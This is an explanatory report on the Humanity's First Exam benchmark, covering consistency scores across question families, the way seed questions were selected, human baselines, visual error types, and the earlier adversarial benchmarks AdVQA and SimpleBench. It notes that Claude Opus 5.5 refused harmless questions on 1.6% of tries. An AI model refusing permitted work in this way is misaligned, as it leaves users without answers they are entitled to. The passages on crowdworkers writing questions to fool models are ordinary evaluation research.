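| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

The top five models answered correctly on 96% to 98% of single tries but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. With only 136 families, their margins of error on that measure are four to six points, so the order of second to fifth place is uncertain.

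A single failure makes a whole family count as failed, so rare problems have a large effect on the score. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer on 1.6% of tries, although the questions were harmless. Counting those refusals as correct would raise its family pass^4 from 63.0% to 67.4%.

The top five models all scored 100% on family pass@4. Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models' errors on elementary tasks come mostly from inconsistency and rarely from a lack of ability. The scores for single questions support this only in part. Extra tries hardly help GPT-6.2 Astra, whose pass@4 is almost the same as its pass@1. Its scores imply that it gets about eleven questions wrong nearly every time. Averaged over the 18 models, questions that a model missed on all six tries account for about half of the shortfall in family pass^4.

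Some of those eleven questions could have incorrect answer keys. Claude Fable 5.2 reviewed the answers marked wrong and judged about 3% of them, around 170, possibly correct or defensible. One or two questions with incorrect keys would produce that many if all 18 models were marked wrong on every try. Two such questions would barely affect the weaker models' scores but would make up nearly a fifth of the questions GPT-6.2 Astra consistently misses.

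### Could the failures be bad luck?

The rule for choosing seeds can't tell a weakness from an accident. Suppose that each of the five models gets a question wrong 3% of the time and that the tries are independent. The chance of at least one miss in 20 tries is

1 − 0.97²⁰ = 0.46, or 46%.

Nearly half of such ordinary questions would qualify. The rule also gave the weakest model a lot of influence, because one error by any of the five models was enough for a question to qualify. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered correctly on only 64.7% of its tries on the finished test. If it gets a question right at that rate, its four tries alone give the question an 82% chance of qualifying, even if the other models never fail.

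Selecting the variants the same way doesn't solve the problem. A question that models get wrong 3% of the time has a 57% chance of getting at least one wrong answer in 28 tries across seven models, and writers could presumably try other variants if the models answered the first ones correctly.

Running the questions again is a better check, because chance errors are unlikely to repeat. Four of the five models that screened the seeds later took the finished test, with six new tries per question. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each got about 16% of the answers wrong, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite got 35% wrong, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 40% wrong. If the rule had mainly selected questions that models miss 3% of the time by chance, all four would have scored about 97%.

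The newer models provide further evidence because sixteen of the 18 came out after the writing had ended, so the writers could not have picked questions because those models happened to miss them. The models' answers did influence the audit and the choice of which variant to drop, which may have made the test slightly harder for them.

Gemini 4 Neon, for example, was right on 96.8% of tries. If its errors had been random, it would have got all 16 answers in a family right only 59% of the time. If it had got each question either always right or always wrong, with the questions it missed scattered at random, the figure would have been 88%. The actual figure was 85.8%, so most of its errors must have been repeated misses on the same questions.

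Different models also tend to miss the same question in a family. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question, with 78 failures in 108 tries. The other three questions had 11 failures in total. The models may share a weakness, or the question may have a fault that the audit missed.

Failing one question in a family is a poor predictor of how a model will do on the others. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on just one question. The weakness therefore often lies in a particular picture or wording, so it would be misleading to say that the model can't count or recognise colours.

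Some variants also differ in more than surface details. One seed shows a sentence with coloured letters and asks for the colour of the second letter in each word. Its variants ask for the third letter of each word on a neon sign, every vowel in a phrase, and the second consonant of each word on a whiteboard. Picking out consonants takes an extra step, so a model that misses only that variant may have done so because the question is harder.

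### People make different mistakes

Four people tried each seed with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and the models had no search or calculator either. People were right 80.3% of the time on the 315 candidate seeds and 90.8% on the 136 that remained. The second figure is higher partly because the researchers removed every seed that fewer than three people solved.

Even so, it is below the best models' accuracy on a single try. Kelly and colleagues did not measure people's consistency, since nobody answered a whole family of questions or the same question repeatedly. As a rough guide, a person with a 90.8% chance of answering each of four questions correctly would get all four right 68% of the time if errors were independent. HFE therefore doesn't show that people are more reliable than leading models on these tasks.

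People and models failed on different questions. People were most accurate on vision seeds (84%) and least accurate on mathematical and rule-following seeds (76%), while models averaged 83% and 98% on those categories. The human figures include seeds that the researchers later removed, so only the order of the categories is comparable. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. People also made careless mistakes. When asked about an event that never happened, three of four named a real treaty.

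Questions that are easier for people are not necessarily easier for models. On the final seeds that all four people solved, the models averaged 89% on single tries, compared with 93% on those that one person missed.

### Images and extra reasoning

Errors in visual perception account for 73% of the wrong answers, although only 58% of the questions include an image. Models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of wrong answers and miscounted objects in 23%. Many of the miscounts were only slightly wrong, for example off by one. Models also struggled with partly hidden objects, such as keys bunched on a ring. In 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle when the writer had changed a detail.

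These shares are based on labels from Claude Fable 5.2, which read one failed response per model and question. Gemini 4 Carbon repeated the labeling and chose the same cause in 84% of cases. The researchers spot-checked the labels but had no human annotators validate them, so the exact percentages are less certain than the finding that a large share of the errors were visual.

Letting a model reason for longer helped much more with text and symbols than with images. The table gives family pass^4 at low effort and at the highest effort tested.

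| Model | Mathematics and rules, low | Mathematics and rules, highest | Vision, low | Vision, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 57.2% | 98.3% | 83.7% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.1% | 97.5% | 66.8% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 95.8% | 97.5% | 81.8% | 77.3% |

Gemini 4 Neon seems to be an exception, but "low" effort means something different for each model. Neon used an average of 787 tokens (short pieces of text) to reason about each question, while Gemini 4 Carbon used 29. A few hundred tokens may be enough to work through most of the symbolic tasks.

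Averaged over the 18 models, extra reasoning effort raised family pass^4 by 28.5 points on following strict instructions and by 1.9 points on counting objects. Reasoning step by step lets a model catch a slip in sorting a list or reversing a word. It probably helps less with counting because a model that has misread the picture reasons from wrong information.

### Fooling a model with photographs in 2021

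In *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering*, Sheng, Singh and colleagues (2021) looked for similar failures by having crowdworkers on Dynabench write questions against a live model. Workers saw a photograph and asked questions about it until the model got one wrong. The model had won a 2020 contest on an ordinary set of questions about photographs. Two other workers checked that the model's answer was wrong and that the question was valid, and a third broke ties. Ten people then answered each accepted question to provide the answer key.

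The resulting test, AdVQA, has 28,522 questions. One question is how many cartoon drawings are on a cat's tie. The correct answer is four, but three models answered one, one and two.

Sheng and colleagues' annotators needed an average of 5.25 tries and 226 seconds per success, not much less than the 5.7 tries and 283 seconds ANLI's workers needed. Sheng and colleagues report a validated fooling rate of 37.7%, compared with 9.5% for ANLI, and suggest that fooling a model is much easier with images. But one success in 5.25 tries is a rate of only 19%, so the 37.7% probably leaves out many failed tries. HFE can't be compared because Kelly and colleagues report only the seeds that qualified.

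The 2021 model's misses were repeatable. When the researchers ran it again on questions where people fully agreed on the answer, it got about 0.1% right. Those failures could still be specific to one training run, as they were in "Beat the AI". On the full test, the original scored 10.3%, while a copy trained from a different random start scored 26.6%, about as well as unrelated models.

The questions nevertheless exposed weaknesses that the models had in common. People scored 91.2% on AdVQA, and the best model scored 33.5%. Always giving the most common answer for each type of question would have scored 27.4%. The best model was designed to read text in images, which many of the questions required. The leading models of 2026 get most of HFE's image questions right, though counting is still one of their main sources of error.

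### A human baseline that models overtook

SimpleBench tests everyday reasoning with more than 200 multiple-choice text questions involving space, time, social situations and trick wording. Its creator wrote on *Simple Bench*, an early version of the project's website, that even smart high-school students could score over 90%, while leading models scored under 50%. The nine people later tested for the human baseline averaged 83.7%.

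Models have since closed the gap. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7% on SimpleBench, and Gemini 3 Pro Preview later scored 76.4%. Claude Fable then reached 81.9%, and Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 86.6% in September 2026. The SimpleBench team has crossed out the statement on its website that people outperform every model tested.

These figures don't establish exactly when models overtook people. According to Tabbit, each of the nine people answered 25 random questions, so the human baseline comes from about 225 answers. Its margin of error is at least five percentage points either way, and Claude Fable's 81.9% was already within that margin. The model scores are averages over five runs, so they don't show how many questions a model gets right every time.

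### The Kaggle contest

Google published 112 of HFE's questions and kept the other 432 private so that developers can't train on the whole test. When Kelly and colleagues launched the test on November 24, 2026, Google also opened a contest on Kaggle, its data-science competition site, where anyone can submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the prizes are $50,000 worth of Kaggle merchandise and that winning entries should help shape later versions of the test.

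The contest runs until December 15, so there were no results in early December. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that four days after the launch, the public leaderboard still had the same order as in the original study.

When many people search for questions that a model gets wrong, accidental misses will be common. If 1,000 people each ask a model one question that it gets wrong 3% of the time, about 30 of them will see a mistake they could submit. The organisers could filter out most of these by running every entry ten more times and requiring at least two misses. Only about 3% of the accidental misses would pass, compared with 99% of questions that the model gets wrong half the time. But the filter would also reject about three quarters of the questions that a model misses one time in ten. Those occasional failures are much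 of what HFE is meant to measure, and the organisers would have to run each question many more times to keep them.
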